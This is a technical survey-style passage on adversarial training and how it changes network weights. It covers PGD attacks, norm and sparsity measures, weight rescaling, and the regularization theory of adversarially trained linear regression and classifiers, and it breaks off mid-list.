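# How adversarial training changes a model's weights

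## Adversarial training and how its effect on weights is measured

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning model give the same answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. A network that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly can mislabel them after an attacker changes each pixel by an amount too small to see. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. During adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the alteration to each example that most increases the current model's error, and the model then learns from the altered example instead of the original used in standard training.

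Most research on adversarial training measures how well the resulting models withstand attack. A smaller literature examines their weights, the numbers, often millions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes. Adversarial training affects how large the weights are, how many are close to zero and how varied they are, but published findings conflict on whether it increases or decreases each of these. Some of the conflict comes from differences between the networks, and some comes from the choice of measure, because two reasonable measures can rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders.

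### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual mathematical form. Write x for an input, y for its correct label, θ for the weights and L for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Standard training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. Adversarial training lets an attacker add a perturbation δ to each input first:

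$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The perturbation radius ε is the size of the largest change the attacker may make, and the norm determines how that size is measured. An ℓ∞ attack limits the change to each coordinate, so every pixel may change by up to ε. An ℓ2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them.

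For a deep network nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. Against an ℓ∞ limit it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation inside the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its sign shows, for each pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss.
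3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the harmful direction, ignoring how steep the gradient is.
4. Where a pixel's total change now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale and seven steps of size 2. If a pixel had already risen by 7 and its gradient was positive, the next step would bring the total change to 9, and the projection would reduce it to 8. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used a radius of 0.3 on a 0–1 scale and forty steps of 0.01. For an ℓ2 attack, the step follows the gradient's actual direction, and the projection shortens the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes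 a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at a large radius overfitted to them and had no resistance to PGD.

The outer minimization is ordinary training on the altered inputs. The algorithm holds δ fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and takes a step downhill. Danskin's theorem justifies this step by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation is a descent direction for the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum, and neither assumption holds for a real network attacked with PGD. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on seeing the adversarial loss fall steadily in their experiments. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. It ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss, which suggests that gradient-based search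 rarely misses a much worse one. An isolated worse point could still exist, so "worst case" in experiments means the worst perturbation that PGD found.

### Accuracy, its cost and the generalization gap

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on test inputs after an attack. The accuracy drop is the clean accuracy a model loses when it is trained adversarially instead of with standard training. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. It reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a drop of 7.9 percentage points. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the name of the attack. Many researchers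 now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) estimated how much accuracy on clean images is lost in 184 of the 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, by comparing each with a standard model of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, the average loss was 7.59 points for models defending against ℓ∞ attacks and 3.50 points for those defending against a comparatively weak ℓ2 attack. It was 8.52 points on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and 17.47 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. These figures are rough because 94 of the models were compared with a related architecture, and the standard models' accuracies come from published work with its own training recipes. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 figure drops to 13.96.

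The generalization gap is test error minus training error. The standard gap is measured on clean inputs and the robust gap on attacked ones, and the two can behave very differently. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked a network through adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Its robust test error fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while its robust loss on the training images kept falling. Standard training seldom shows this pattern, and most practitioners run it to the end.

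### The dual norm

In a linear model with output w·x + b, a perturbation δ changes the output by w·δ, and an attacker with radius ε can change it by at most ε times the dual norm of w. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) defines the dual norm of w as the largest value of w·u over all vectors u of length at most 1 in the attacker's norm.

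Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best attack moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The contributions add up to ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), so the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best attack points along w, and the dual norm is also the ℓ2 norm.

The weight vectors (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) both have an ℓ2 norm of 3, so an ℓ2 attack with radius 0.1 can change either linear model's output by up to 0.3. Their ℓ1 norms are 3 and 6, so an ℓ∞ attack with the same radius can change the first model's output by up to 0.3 and the second's by up to 0.6. Spreading the weight over more coordinates while keeping the ℓ2 norm fixed therefore increases vulnerability only to the ℓ∞ attack. A deep network has no single weight vector w, but near any given input, the derivative of its output with respect to the input (the input gradient) plays much the same role.

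### Measures of size, sparsity and rank

Researchers usually report the size of weights using one of three norms. For a weight matrix W, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is the ℓ2 norm of the matrix written out as one long vector. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which W can stretch an input. The notation can be confusing because ‖W‖₂ commonly means the spectral norm of a matrix, as it does in *S2O* (2026), but the same symbol around a vector means its Euclidean length. A single figure for a whole network may be the sum or the product of its layers' norms.

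Sparsity is harder to measure because trained weights are rarely exactly zero. The simplest measure is the share of weights whose absolute value falls below some threshold, or the share of whole convolutional filters (the small grids of weights that an image network slides across its input) that do. Other measures avoid the threshold by comparing norms. The table applies the main measures to the same two vectors, where N is the number of entries.

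| Measure | Formula | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm | sum of absolute values | 3 | 6 |
| ℓ2 or Frobenius norm | root of the sum of squares | 3 | 3 |
| Share of entries up to 0.1 | count ÷ N | 75% | 0% |
| Share of entries up to 2 | count ÷ N | 75% | 100% |
| Effective sparsity | ℓ1 ÷ ℓ2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hoyer sparsity | (√N − ℓ1/ℓ2) ÷ (√N − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Gini index | see below | 0.75 | 0 |

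With a threshold of 2, the evenly spread vector counts as the sparser one, which is clearly wrong. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, object to thresholded counts because the result depends on the threshold the researcher picks.

Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) used effective sparsity to study adversarial training in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*. Effective sparsity is the ratio of a vector's L1 norm to its L2 norm. It ranges from 1, for a single nonzero entry, to √N, for N entries of equal size. The name is misleading because a lower value means a sparser vector. Hoyer sparsity reverses and rescales the same ratio to range from 0 to 1, with 1 the sparsest.

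The Gini index comes from the study of unequal incomes. Sort the absolute values from smallest to largest, write w₍ₖ₎ for the k-th of them, and compute

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{w_{(k)}}{\|w\|_1}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac{1}{2}}{N}$$

It is 0 when all entries are equal and approaches 1 when only one of very many entries is nonzero. With four entries, its maximum is 0.75.

Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six requirements, such as that multiplying every entry by the same number should leave sparsity unchanged and that appending zeros should increase it. Only the Gini index met all six. One requirement matters especially when comparing networks of different sizes, which is that joining a vector to a copy of itself should not change its sparsity. Joining (3, 0, 0, 0) to a copy of itself leaves its Gini index at 0.75 but lowers its Hoyer sparsity from 1 to 0.77,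 even though the share of nonzero entries stays the same. Hoyer sparsity is therefore safest for comparing layers of equal size.

A matrix can also be simple without containing zeros, if its rows are nearly copies of one another. Effective rank measures this kind of redundancy. Langenberg and colleagues define it as the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) divided by the Frobenius norm. This is effective sparsity applied to the singular values instead of the entries. A sparser matrix can still have a higher effective rank. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix (singular values 1 and 1) is sparser than the 2×2 matrix of ones (singular values 2 and 0), with an effective sparsity of 1.41 against 2, but its effective rank is higher, at 1.41 against 1.

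Langenberg and colleagues first flatten each filter of a convolutional layer into one row of a matrix. The full convolution matrix repeats each of this matrix's singular values once per image patch, which multiplies the effective rank by a constant. The constant cancels in a comparison of two networks with the same architecture.

"Effective rank" also has a second definition, introduced by Roy and Vetterli in 2007, which uses the entropy of the singular values. For a matrix with n equal singular values, this definition gives n while the ratio gives √n, so values from the two should not be compared directly. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) cites Roy and Vetterli when it introduces the term, but then cites results from Langenberg and colleagues that are based on the ratio.

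### Why raw norms mislead

Every measure so far describes the weights, and the weights are not the function that the network computes. Most of the networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number α simply multiplies its output by α. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, drew the consequence: multiply all the weights of one layer by α, divide those of the next by α, and the network gives exactly the same output for every input. (With biases, the first layer's biases need the same factor.)

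If two successive layers each have a Frobenius norm of 5, multiplying the first by 10 and dividing the second by 10 changes the norms to 50 and 0.5. The sum of the norms rises from 10 to 50.5, although the network's behaviour is unchanged. The share of weights below a fixed cut-off also changes, because every weight in the second layer shrinks to a tenth of its size and many more fall below the cut-off. The product of the norms stays at 25. Effective sparsity, Hoyer sparsity, the Gini index and effective rank also stay the same within each layer, because each is a ratio in which the scaling factor cancels.

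Hoyer sparsity and the Gini index can change when hidden units are rescaled individually. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes this rescaling, which multiplies the weights coming into a unit by α and divides those going out by α. For example, if a layer has two units, each with incoming weights (1, 1), its Hoyer sparsity and Gini index are both 0. Rescaling the first unit by 10 changes the layer's incoming weights to 10, 10, 1 and 1, which raises Hoyer sparsity to 0.45 and the Gini index to 0.41 without changing the network's function.

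How much rescaling matters in practice depends on training. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, favours the rescaling with the smallest sum of squared weights, so it removes much of the freedom to rescale a plain ReLU network. Researchers can also divide norms by the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so that a network gets no advantage from larger outputs alone. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats invariance to rescaling as desirable but not essential, since large networks can compute the same function with different weights in other ways too. That seems right, because a raw norm is still evidence if nothing else has pushed the two networks to different scales.

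Normalization layers make such a push likely. Batch normalization, the most common kind, subtracts the average of a layer's outputs over a batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the weights in front of it doubles both the average and the standard deviation, so the normalized output stays the same. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that the next layer does not need to compensate in this case. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list similar weight changes that leave the output the same under layer, group and weight normalization.

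The scale of such weights still affects training. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, showed that multiplying them by α divides their gradient by α, so larger weights learn more slowly. An ℓ2 penalty on them does little to restrict what the network can compute. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) attributes nearly all of the penalty's benefit in batch-normalized networks to keeping learning from slowing down.

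Gradient steps on a normalized layer's weights are perpendicular to the weight vector, so they lengthen it, while weight decay shortens it. According to *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019), these effects balance at a norm that depends on the learning rate, and each cut in the learning rate makes the norm drift towards a new balance. The norm of a normalized layer's weights therefore depends largely on the optimizer's settings.

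### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two networks compared to measure the effect of adversarial training should not differ in anything else that affects their weights. They need the same architecture, because the number of weights alone affects every norm. They also need the same training data. Bunzel reports that 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ attacks on RobustBench trained on additional data.

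Weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights during training, also has to match, and in published work it often does not. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tabulated the settings behind 21 methods tested on CIFAR-10. Weight decay ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0005, and training length from 30 to 300 passes through the data. When they varied weight decay alone, going from the lowest value to the highest raised the robust accuracy of one wide residual network from 49.45% to 56.60%, but its clean accuracy only from 85.87% to 86.07%. Two models can therefore have similar clean accuracy even when one was trained with five times the weight decay of the other.

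Differences in training length are a problem even within single studies. Langenberg and colleagues made their adversarial models by training finished standard models further on attacked inputs. The clean accuracy of their small MNIST network rose from 95.08% to 96.89%, which may be due entirely to the longer training rather than the attacked inputs. The same may be true of any change in its weights.

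The stopping point also affects the measurement. Robust test error rises late in training, so many researchers keep the adversarial model from its best checkpoint and the standard model from the end of its run. In Rice and colleagues' experiment, the best checkpoint came just after a cut in the learning rate, when the weights in front of a normalization layer start to drift. A norm measured at that checkpoint is probably still changing.

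Lunk and colleagues' experimental design is close to ideal, although they measured input gradients rather than weights. They trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation radii with weight decay fixed, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They also ran separate experiments on weight decay and on ℓ2 attacks to see whether either produced the same effect by itself.

Even when adversarial and standard training use identical settings, the loss on an attacked example is higher than on the clean original, usually by a wide margin, so the same weight decay is weaker relative to the data loss. No choice of coefficient removes that imbalance, and it can make an adversarially trained network's weights larger even where the attack itself tends to make them smaller.

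## Linear regression, where adversarial training acts as a penalty on the weights

Linear regression predicts a number y from an input vector x by computing xᵀβ, where β is a vector of weights. The worst perturbation of x has an exact formula, so attacking the model doesn't require PGD. This formula also lets researchers derive what adversarial training does to the weights instead of estimating it from trained models.

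### How the attack becomes a penalty

Write r = y − xᵀβ for the residual, the error the model makes on an unaltered example. A perturbation δ turns it into r − δᵀβ. An attacker with radius ε can give δᵀβ any value between −ε‖β‖\* and ε‖β‖\*, where ‖β‖\* is the dual norm of the weights (ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 for ℓ2 attacks). The squared error is largest when the attacker pushes the residual as far as possible from zero, in the direction it already points:

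$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-(x+\delta)^\top\beta\big)^2=\big(|y-x^\top\beta|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2$$

If the residual is −0.5, the dual norm of the weights is 2 and ε is 0.1, the attacker raises the squared error from 0.25 to (0.5 + 0.1 × 2)² = 0.49. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis on this identity and proves a general version for convex losses, which also covers linear classifiers.

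Averaging over n training examples and multiplying out the square gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2\;+\;2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|r_i|\;+\;\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$$

The first term is the loss that standard training minimizes, and the other two penalize large weights. Statisticians have long used similar penalties for other reasons. The lasso adds λ‖β‖₁ to the average squared error, and ridge regression adds λ‖β‖₂², where λ sets the strength. In adversarial training the strength also depends on the average absolute residual, so the same weights are penalized more when the model fits badly.

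The shape of the norm determines whether individual weights reach zero. Moving one weight from zero to a small value h adds h to the ℓ1 norm, however small h is. If this reduces the error by less than it increases the penalty, the weight stays at exactly zero. The ℓ2 norm rises by only about h²/(2‖β‖₂) if the other weights are not all zero, so almost any feature with some use keeps a nonzero weight. ℓ∞ training therefore gives sparse solutions like the lasso's, while ℓ2 training, like ridge regression, shrinks weights without removing features one at a time. ℓ2 training can still remove all the features at once, because the ℓ2 norm has a sharp corner where all the weights are zero. Ridge regression squares the norm, which removes that corner.

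### A single example with two features

Suppose the training set is one point, x = (2, 1) with y = 2. The adversarial loss is then the square of |2 − 2β₁ − β₂| + ε‖β‖\*. Since this sum is never negative, the weights that minimize it also minimize its square, so adversarial training amounts to minimizing the sum itself.

Under an ℓ∞ attack, each unit of weight adds ε to the penalty on either feature, but it reduces the residual by 2 on the first feature and by only 1 on the second, so all the weight goes on the first. For any radius below 2, increasing that weight lowers the loss until the residual reaches zero, which gives (1, 0). Above 2, the best weights are (0, 0), and at exactly 2, every point between the two solutions is equally good.

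Under an ℓ2 attack, moving the weights along x reduces the residual fastest, by √5 per unit of length. Training returns the weights (0.8, 0.4) for attack radii below √5 ≈ 2.24 and (0, 0) for larger radii.

The lasso and ridge regression give weights in the same directions as adversarial training, but the weights shrink smoothly as λ grows. For this data point, the lasso gives (1 − λ/8, 0) until the weights reach zero at λ = 8, and ridge gives (4, 2)/(5 + λ), which never reaches zero. Neither fits the point exactly at any positive λ.

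Gradient descent on the ordinary squared error also ends at (0.8, 0.4) if it starts from zero weights, because every step is a multiple of x. ℓ2 adversarial training below the threshold therefore leaves these weights unchanged. ℓ∞ training reduces their ℓ1 norm from 1.2 to 1 but raises their ℓ2 norm from 0.89 to 1, so even in this simple model, whether adversarial training makes the weights smaller depends on the norm.

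### The two thresholds

The sudden jump in this example is general. When a model has more weights than examples and the training inputs are linearly independent, many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Statisticians call these interpolators. All residuals are zero at an interpolator, so its adversarial loss is ε²‖β‖\*², and the best interpolator is the one with the smallest dual norm. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that this minimum-norm interpolator beats every other weight vector, or at least ties, for all radii up to

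$$\bar\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n\,\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty},\qquad \hat\alpha=\arg\max_{\|X^\top\alpha\|\le 1}\alpha^\top y$$

and for no larger radius. Here X is the matrix with the training inputs as rows, y is now the vector of all targets, and the constraint on α uses the attacker's norm. A standard convex solver can compute α̂.

The vector α̂ has one entry per example, which gives the rate at which the minimum norm changes as that example's target changes. Suppose the model stops fitting example i exactly and accepts a small residual h. Its dual norm can fall by about |α̂ᵢ|h, which reduces the penalty by ε|α̂ᵢ|h, while the average absolute residual rises by h/n. Near an interpolator both effects enter the loss with the same multiplier, so accepting the residual lowers the loss only if ε|α̂ᵢ| is more than 1/n. The limit ε̄ is the radius at which this first happens for the example with the largest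 |α̂ᵢ|. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) showed that if several vectors α solve the maximization, the formula needs the one whose largest entry is smallest.

In lasso and ridge regression, a residual of h adds h² to the squared error but reduces the penalty in proportion to h. A small enough residual therefore always lowers the total loss, so both methods approach an interpolator only as λ goes to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues compared these methods with adversarial training in a simulation with 60 examples and 200 features. As they reduced the radius, the training error of the adversarially trained models fell abruptly at the computed threshold, while the errors of the lasso and ridge fell gradually.

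The other threshold applies with any number of weights. Zero weights minimize the adversarial loss exactly when

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1}$$

with the numerator again in the attacker's norm. A small step away from zero reduces the squared errors at a rate of at most ‖Xᵀy‖ per unit of dual norm, and the penalty rises at a rate of ε‖y‖₁. Once the second rate is at least as large as the first, no step helps. For the single point above, ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁ is 4/2 = 2 under an ℓ∞ attack and 2√5/2 = √5 under an ℓ2 attack. Both match the limits of interpolation, so the solution jumps straight from an exact fit to zero. With more data there is usually a range between the two thresholds.

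A minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator can still be vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks, because its ℓ1 norm can be up to √d times its ℓ2 norm, where d is the number of weights. Ribeiro and colleagues use this √d factor to explain why adding features can make such a model less robust.

### Between the thresholds

A second small example shows what happens when the data rule out an exact fit. Take one feature with x = 1 for both examples, and targets of 1 and 3. Standard training gives a coefficient of 2, the average of the targets. While the coefficient β is between 1 and 3, the adversarial loss is half of

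$$\big((1+\varepsilon)\beta-1\big)^2+\big(3-(1-\varepsilon)\beta\big)^2$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives β = (2 − ε)/(1 + ε²). β falls to 1 when ε² + ε = 1, or ε ≈ 0.618.

| Radius ε | Coefficient | Mean squared error on unaltered data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.65 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.64 |
| 0.618 to just below 1 | 1 | 2 |
| above 1 | 0 | 5 |

The coefficient stays at 1 because it fits the first example exactly, and moving it either way would create a new residual for the attacker to enlarge. At ε = 1, which is also the value of ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, every coefficient from 0 to 1 has the same adversarial loss, so the coefficient can drop to zero. That drop raises the error on unaltered data from 2 to 5. Neither the lasso nor ridge regression keeps the coefficient at a nonzero value as the penalty grows. The lasso's coefficient is 2 − λ/2 until it reaches zero, and ridge regression's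 is 2/(1 + λ).

On real data the resemblance to the classical methods can be much closer. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) used a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables: age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood measurements. They trained models to predict a measure of disease progression a year later, using 200 values of the radius ε, and plotted each coefficient against ε. Under ℓ∞ training, coefficients reached exactly zero at different radii, along paths that look almost the same as the lasso's. The ℓ2 paths resembled those of ridge regression until ε reached about 0.3, where all ten coefficients dropped to zero together, whereas ridge coefficients only decay towards zero.

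The 2023 analysis gives conditions under which the match is exact. Every feature must have mean zero over the training set, every target must be positive, and no prediction may be larger in absolute value than its target. Every residual is then non-negative, and because the centred features make the predictions average to zero, the average absolute residual is simply the average target ȳ. The strength of the penalty no longer depends on the fit, and adversarial training minimizes

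$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-x_i^\top\beta\big)^2+\big(\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*+\bar y\big)^2$$

For each radius ε, adversarial training has the same solution as the lasso (for ℓ∞) or ridge regression (for ℓ2) with some penalty strength λ, although no formula converts ε into λ. When ℓ2 training sets all the weights to zero, the corresponding λ is infinite.

These conditions are unusual, because most analysts would subtract the average from the targets or fit an intercept, and the residuals would then have both signs. Ribeiro and colleagues show that the equivalence still holds approximately in that situation if the features come from a distribution symmetric around zero, and that it holds more closely as the number of examples grows. The diabetes paths stay almost the same as the lasso's even where the exact conditions fail. The paths do differ in the one-feature example, which violates the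 exact conditions badly because both inputs are 1 and the feature's mean is not zero.

### Choosing the radius without knowing the noise

The best λ for the lasso depends on how noisy the targets are, which analysts rarely know. The square-root lasso avoids this problem by minimizing the square root of the average squared error plus λ‖β‖₁, and ℓ∞ training avoids it too. For targets generated by true weights plus a noise vector e, Ribeiro and colleagues bound the prediction error of ℓ∞ training on the training inputs for any radius above 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required radius stays the same. The matching condition for the lasso is λ > 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/n, so the required λ doubles. The two differ because noisier targets leave larger residuals, which automatically strengthen the adversarial penalty in the expanded loss.

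In practice, a radius proportional to √(log p / n) is enough for a model with p weights and n training examples. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by predicting a trait of wheat from its genes. They set the radius using simulated noise, and ℓ∞ adversarial training predicted the trait about as well as a lasso with λ tuned by cross-validation.

The square-root lasso can also be interpreted as a defence against an attack. Stefansson and colleagues describe a family of such defences, with adversarial training at one end and the square-root lasso at the other. In adversarial training, each example's perturbation has its own limit of ε. For the square-root lasso, only the root-mean-square size of the perturbations across the whole dataset must stay within ε, so an attacker can leave most examples alone and concentrate on those with the largest residuals. Every method in the family has both an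 interpolation threshold and a zero threshold, and none requires knowledge of the noise level. With a suitable radius, the squared prediction error on the training inputs falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2), or as 1/n if few of the true weights are nonzero and the features are not too strongly correlated.

### Whether the zeros are the right ones

A sparse solution is more useful if its zeros belong to features that really have no effect. Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, studied this with a fixed number of features and a growing number of examples n. They let the radius shrink as η/n^γ for positive constants η and γ, and found three regimes for ℓ∞ attacks:

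- If γ is more than ½, the attack fades so quickly that the weights behave like those from standard training, which are almost never exactly zero.
- If γ is ½, weights whose true value is zero have a positive probability of being exactly zero, even in the limit.
- If γ is less than ½, the error in the weights shrinks only as fast as the radius does, and after rescaling it approaches a fixed value instead of a random one.

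ℓ2 attacks produce no such exact zeros in the limit at any of these rates, and the same is true of other ℓp attacks with p strictly between 1 and infinity.

For γ = ½, independent standard normal features and normal noise, Xie and Huo's limiting formula gives the probability that adversarial training estimates a weight as exactly zero when its true value is zero. This probability is about 58% for η = 1 and 89% for η = 2, whatever the noise level.

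Xie and Huo conclude that n^(−1/2) is the only rate that recovers zeros. Their argument holds for radii that shrink faster, but it is weaker for radii that shrink more slowly, because a fixed limit can be zero. With independent normal features and normal noise, the limit is zero for every weight whose true value is zero. The better reason to avoid a slow rate is that it biases the nonzero weights toward zero for longer.

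Some bias remains even at n^(−1/2), and the set of nonzero weights is still wrong with positive probability. Xie and Huo tested several rates on simulated data with ten features, three of them relevant, and very little noise. With 1,000 examples, the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true weights was 0.242 for γ = ⅓, 0.050 for γ = ½ and 0.030 for γ = 1. The fastest-shrinking radius was the most accurate at every sample size they tried, so in this setting sparsity came with less accurate weights. They propose a two-step method that first runs ordinary regression, then allows larger perturbations to features whose estimated weights are small. With a suitable rate, it finds the right set of features with probability approaching 1 and removes the bias in the limit. Its error in the same test was 0.025.

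The n^(−1/2) rate also appears outside regression. In *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation*, Xie (2026) found that a tractable approximation to ℓ∞ training can recover zeros at the same rate when estimating the inverse of a covariance matrix.

### When shrinkage raises ordinary error and when it lowers it

With unlimited data, standard training finds the true weights, and any change to them raises the error on unaltered inputs. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, write the conflict as a formula. If the features and noise are normally distributed and E(β) is the expected squared error on unaltered inputs, the expected squared error under attack is

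$$E(\beta)+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\varepsilon\,\|\beta\|_*\sqrt{E(\beta)}$$

The true weights minimize E(β), zero weights minimize ‖β‖\*, and the most robust weights are a compromise between them. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) proved in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* that, for ℓ2 attacks on independent features of equal variance, the compromise is a scaled-down copy of the true weights. The table gives the errors when the features have variance 1, the true weights have length 1, the noise has variance 1 and ε is 0.5.

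| Weights | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 80% of the true weights | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 52% of the true weights (most robust) | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| Zero | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first 20% of shrinkage achieves about two-thirds of the possible gain in robustness and raises the ordinary error by only 4%. Achieving the remaining third raises the ordinary error by almost five times as much.

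Dohmatob and Scetbon derived a general version of this pattern for any attack norm and any correlations between features. They calculated a level of excess ordinary error at which some model comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness. They call this level the "free lunch" threshold because a model allowed at least this much error need not sacrifice any more accuracy to be that robust. Reaching the threshold still requires giving up some accuracy. For the model in the table, the threshold is the row with 80% of the true weights. A model with less error than the threshold may have to give up robustness.

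With limited data, standard training no longer finds the true weights because it partly fits the noise. Shrinking the weights removes some of that noise along with some of the signal. Javanmard and colleagues calculated the result for ℓ2 training when the numbers of examples and weights are both large, and simulations closely matched their theory. With fewer examples than weights, small and moderate radii reduced the ordinary error, most steeply when the two numbers were nearly equal. The benefit was smaller with somewhat more examples than weights and almost vanished at ten examples per weight, where the error also began to rise at a much smaller radius.

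When weights outnumber examples, ℓ2 training returns the same minimum-norm interpolator for every radius ε below the interpolation threshold ε̄, so the ordinary error cannot change until ε passes ε̄. In the wheat data, the gain beyond the threshold depended on the number of features. With 1,000 genetic features, Ribeiro and colleagues found that both the lasso and ℓ∞ training, each at its best setting, predicted much better than the minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator. As they added more features, the gap between the three methods nearly closed.

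## Linear classification, where weak features lose their weight

A linear classifier predicts one of two labels, y = +1 or y = −1, from the sign of w·x, where x is the input and w is the vector of weights. The score in favour of the correct label is y(w·x). An attacker who can change each feature of x by at most ε (an ℓ∞ limit) can lower this score by up to ε‖w‖₁, where the ℓ₁ norm appears because it is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm.

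### What one training step does to a weight

The usual losses for classification have the form g(−y w·x), where g is a convex function that never decreases. For the logistic loss, g(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). Under attack the loss becomes g(ε‖w‖₁ − y w·x). Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, studied how gradient descent on this loss changes each weight. With a learning rate of 1, a step on one example changes wᵢ by

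$$g'\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y\,w^\top x\big)\,\big(y x_i-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\big)$$

The first factor is the same for every weight. For the logistic loss, it equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong label on the attacked example, so examples the model already handles well contribute little. The second factor is the feature's evidence for the correct label, minus ε times the sign of the weight's current value.

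A feature's strength, aᵢ, is the average of yxᵢ over the data after the feature is shifted so that its averages in the two classes are aᵢ and −aᵢ. If the two factors were unrelated, the expected step would be proportional to aᵢ − ε sgn(wᵢ).

Suppose two features have strengths 0.5 and 0.05, and both have positive weights. In standard training, the expected steps are proportional to 0.5 and 0.05, so both weights grow. Adversarial training with ε = 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from each, giving 0.4 and −0.05, so the first weight still grows but the second shrinks. If the second weight becomes negative, its step becomes proportional to 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, which pushes it back up. The weight on the weak feature therefore ends up fluctuating around zero. Because the steps have finite size, it is rarely exactly zero, so the effect is best measured by counting weights within a small threshold of zero.

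### What the theorem guarantees

The two factors are related, because an example on which a feature gives strong evidence tends to have a low loss and so a small first factor. Chalasani and colleagues' theorem allows for this. It assumes a loss of the form above, features shifted as described, and a group of features that is independent of all the other features once the label is known. Write ḡ′ for the average of the first factor over the data. The theorem has two parts:

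- If every weight in the group is zero, the expected change in each is exactly ḡ′aᵢ, so each weight leaves zero in the right direction.
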